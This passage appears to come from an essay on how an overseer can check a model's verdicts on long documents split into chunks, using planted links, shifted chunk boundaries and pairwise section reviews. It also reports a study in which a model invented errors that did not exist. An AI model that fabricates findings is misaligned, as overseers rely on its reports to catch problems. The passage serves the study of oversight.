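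A person who checks so little text can miss context that shows a report is false. Some of the false reports about model specifications quoted two passages that did seem to conflict, but a nearby exception resolved the conflict. The judgements can also be difficult. When two financial experts separately reviewed GPT-5's other reports of inconsistencies, they agreed on only 59% of them. After discussion, they judged about half to be real inconsistencies.

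A verdict that nothing is wrong is much harder to check, because there is no passage to look at. The overseer has to trust the model, read the whole document or split it again. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking just the tables in a long financial report takes about four hours. If the model says that the company can recover only $100,000 and quotes pages 3 and 90, a lawyer can confirm in minutes what those pages mean, but not that the other 88 pages contain no exception. Reading the whole text in one context therefore helps the model more than it helps the overseer.

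### Planting known links

An overseer can estimate how many links a system loses by planting some. Each planted link is a pair of facts that together change the correct verdict, such as a limit and a definition. Half of the pairs should each fit inside one chunk, and the rest should span different chunks. If the system catches 90% of the pairs within chunks but only 60% of the others, splitting probably causes most of the difference. The overseer needs the pairs within chunks to distinguish lost links from ordinary mistakes.

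The test needs a fair number of links. If 80 out of 100 survive to the final verdict, the true survival rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. Even if all 100 survive, the system could be losing up to 3% of links.

Researchers already use planted errors to test models that read a whole text. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) generates stories in which an event contradicts an established fact. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in over 7,500 contracts, including misused defined terms and broken cross-references. The models they tested were small, are now old, and did poorly. In the larger of two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91% of the contracts with misused terms, but more than half of the contracts it flagged had no planted flaw, which is about as well as it would have done by flagging every contract.

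None of these tests follows a link up a tree of summaries. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) comes closer, because it has a model judge whether each known point from the source appears in a summary fully, partly or not at all. An overseer could repeat that check at every level of the tree and also check that the two facts are still connected.

Planted links may be easier to catch than natural ones. The best model in Lovering and colleagues' main test found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, but no model found more than 11% of the errors that analysts had come across in published financial reports. Those errors mostly involved sums over long tables, with an average of 19 relevant passages each. Famous books are also poor test material, since a model may have memorized the plot. *PRELUDE* (2025) argues that a good test must prevent models from relying on memorization and must require evidence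 from across the text.

The overseer should also confirm that the model received the text. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of a set of research papers and gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to them. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, but only four of the 144 in six batches of eight. It also reported errors that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse on large batches, but acknowledge that the model may have failed to fetch the papers. That seems more likely, since a batch of eight is barely larger than a batch of seven. Either way, searching the papers for each reported error would have exposed the invented ones.

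### Moving the boundaries

In the other test, which needs no planted links, the overseer repeats the whole procedure with different chunk boundaries and compares the verdicts. This is a proposal, since nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an overseer's verdicts. There are hints that it would be informative. Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries changed their book summaries, and *ChunkRank* (2026) notes that a model asked the same question about each chunk may give a different answer for each. Most applications use the answer from the first chunk.

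Some disagreement would come from randomness in the models, so the overseer should also repeat the procedure with the boundaries unchanged. If verdicts differ more often when the boundaries move, some of them depend on an arbitrary choice of where to cut the text.

If the document is split a second time with every boundary moved by half a chunk, any link that spans no more than half a chunk stays whole in at least one of the two versions. This doesn't help with long links, such as one between pages 3 and 90. Those pages end up in different chunks wherever the boundaries fall, so every version could lead to the same wrong verdict.

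To test long links, the overseer has to show distant parts to the same reader. Suppose the contract has ten sections of nine pages, and each reader gets two of them. Five readers can cover the whole contract in one round. Nine rounds are enough to put each of the 45 pairs of sections in front of one reader, as in a tournament where every team plays every other. This means reading the contract nine times, which is practical for a model but rarely for people. The amount of reading also grows quickly, because 100 sections would take 99 rounds.

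No reader would see pages 3, 60 and 90 together, but the readers' answers would still reveal the problem. The reader with pages 3 and 90 would report a limit of $100,000. The reader with pages 3 and 60 would report no limit, and most other readers with page 3 would report $2 million. The overseer would know which pages to read together from these three different answers about the same clause.
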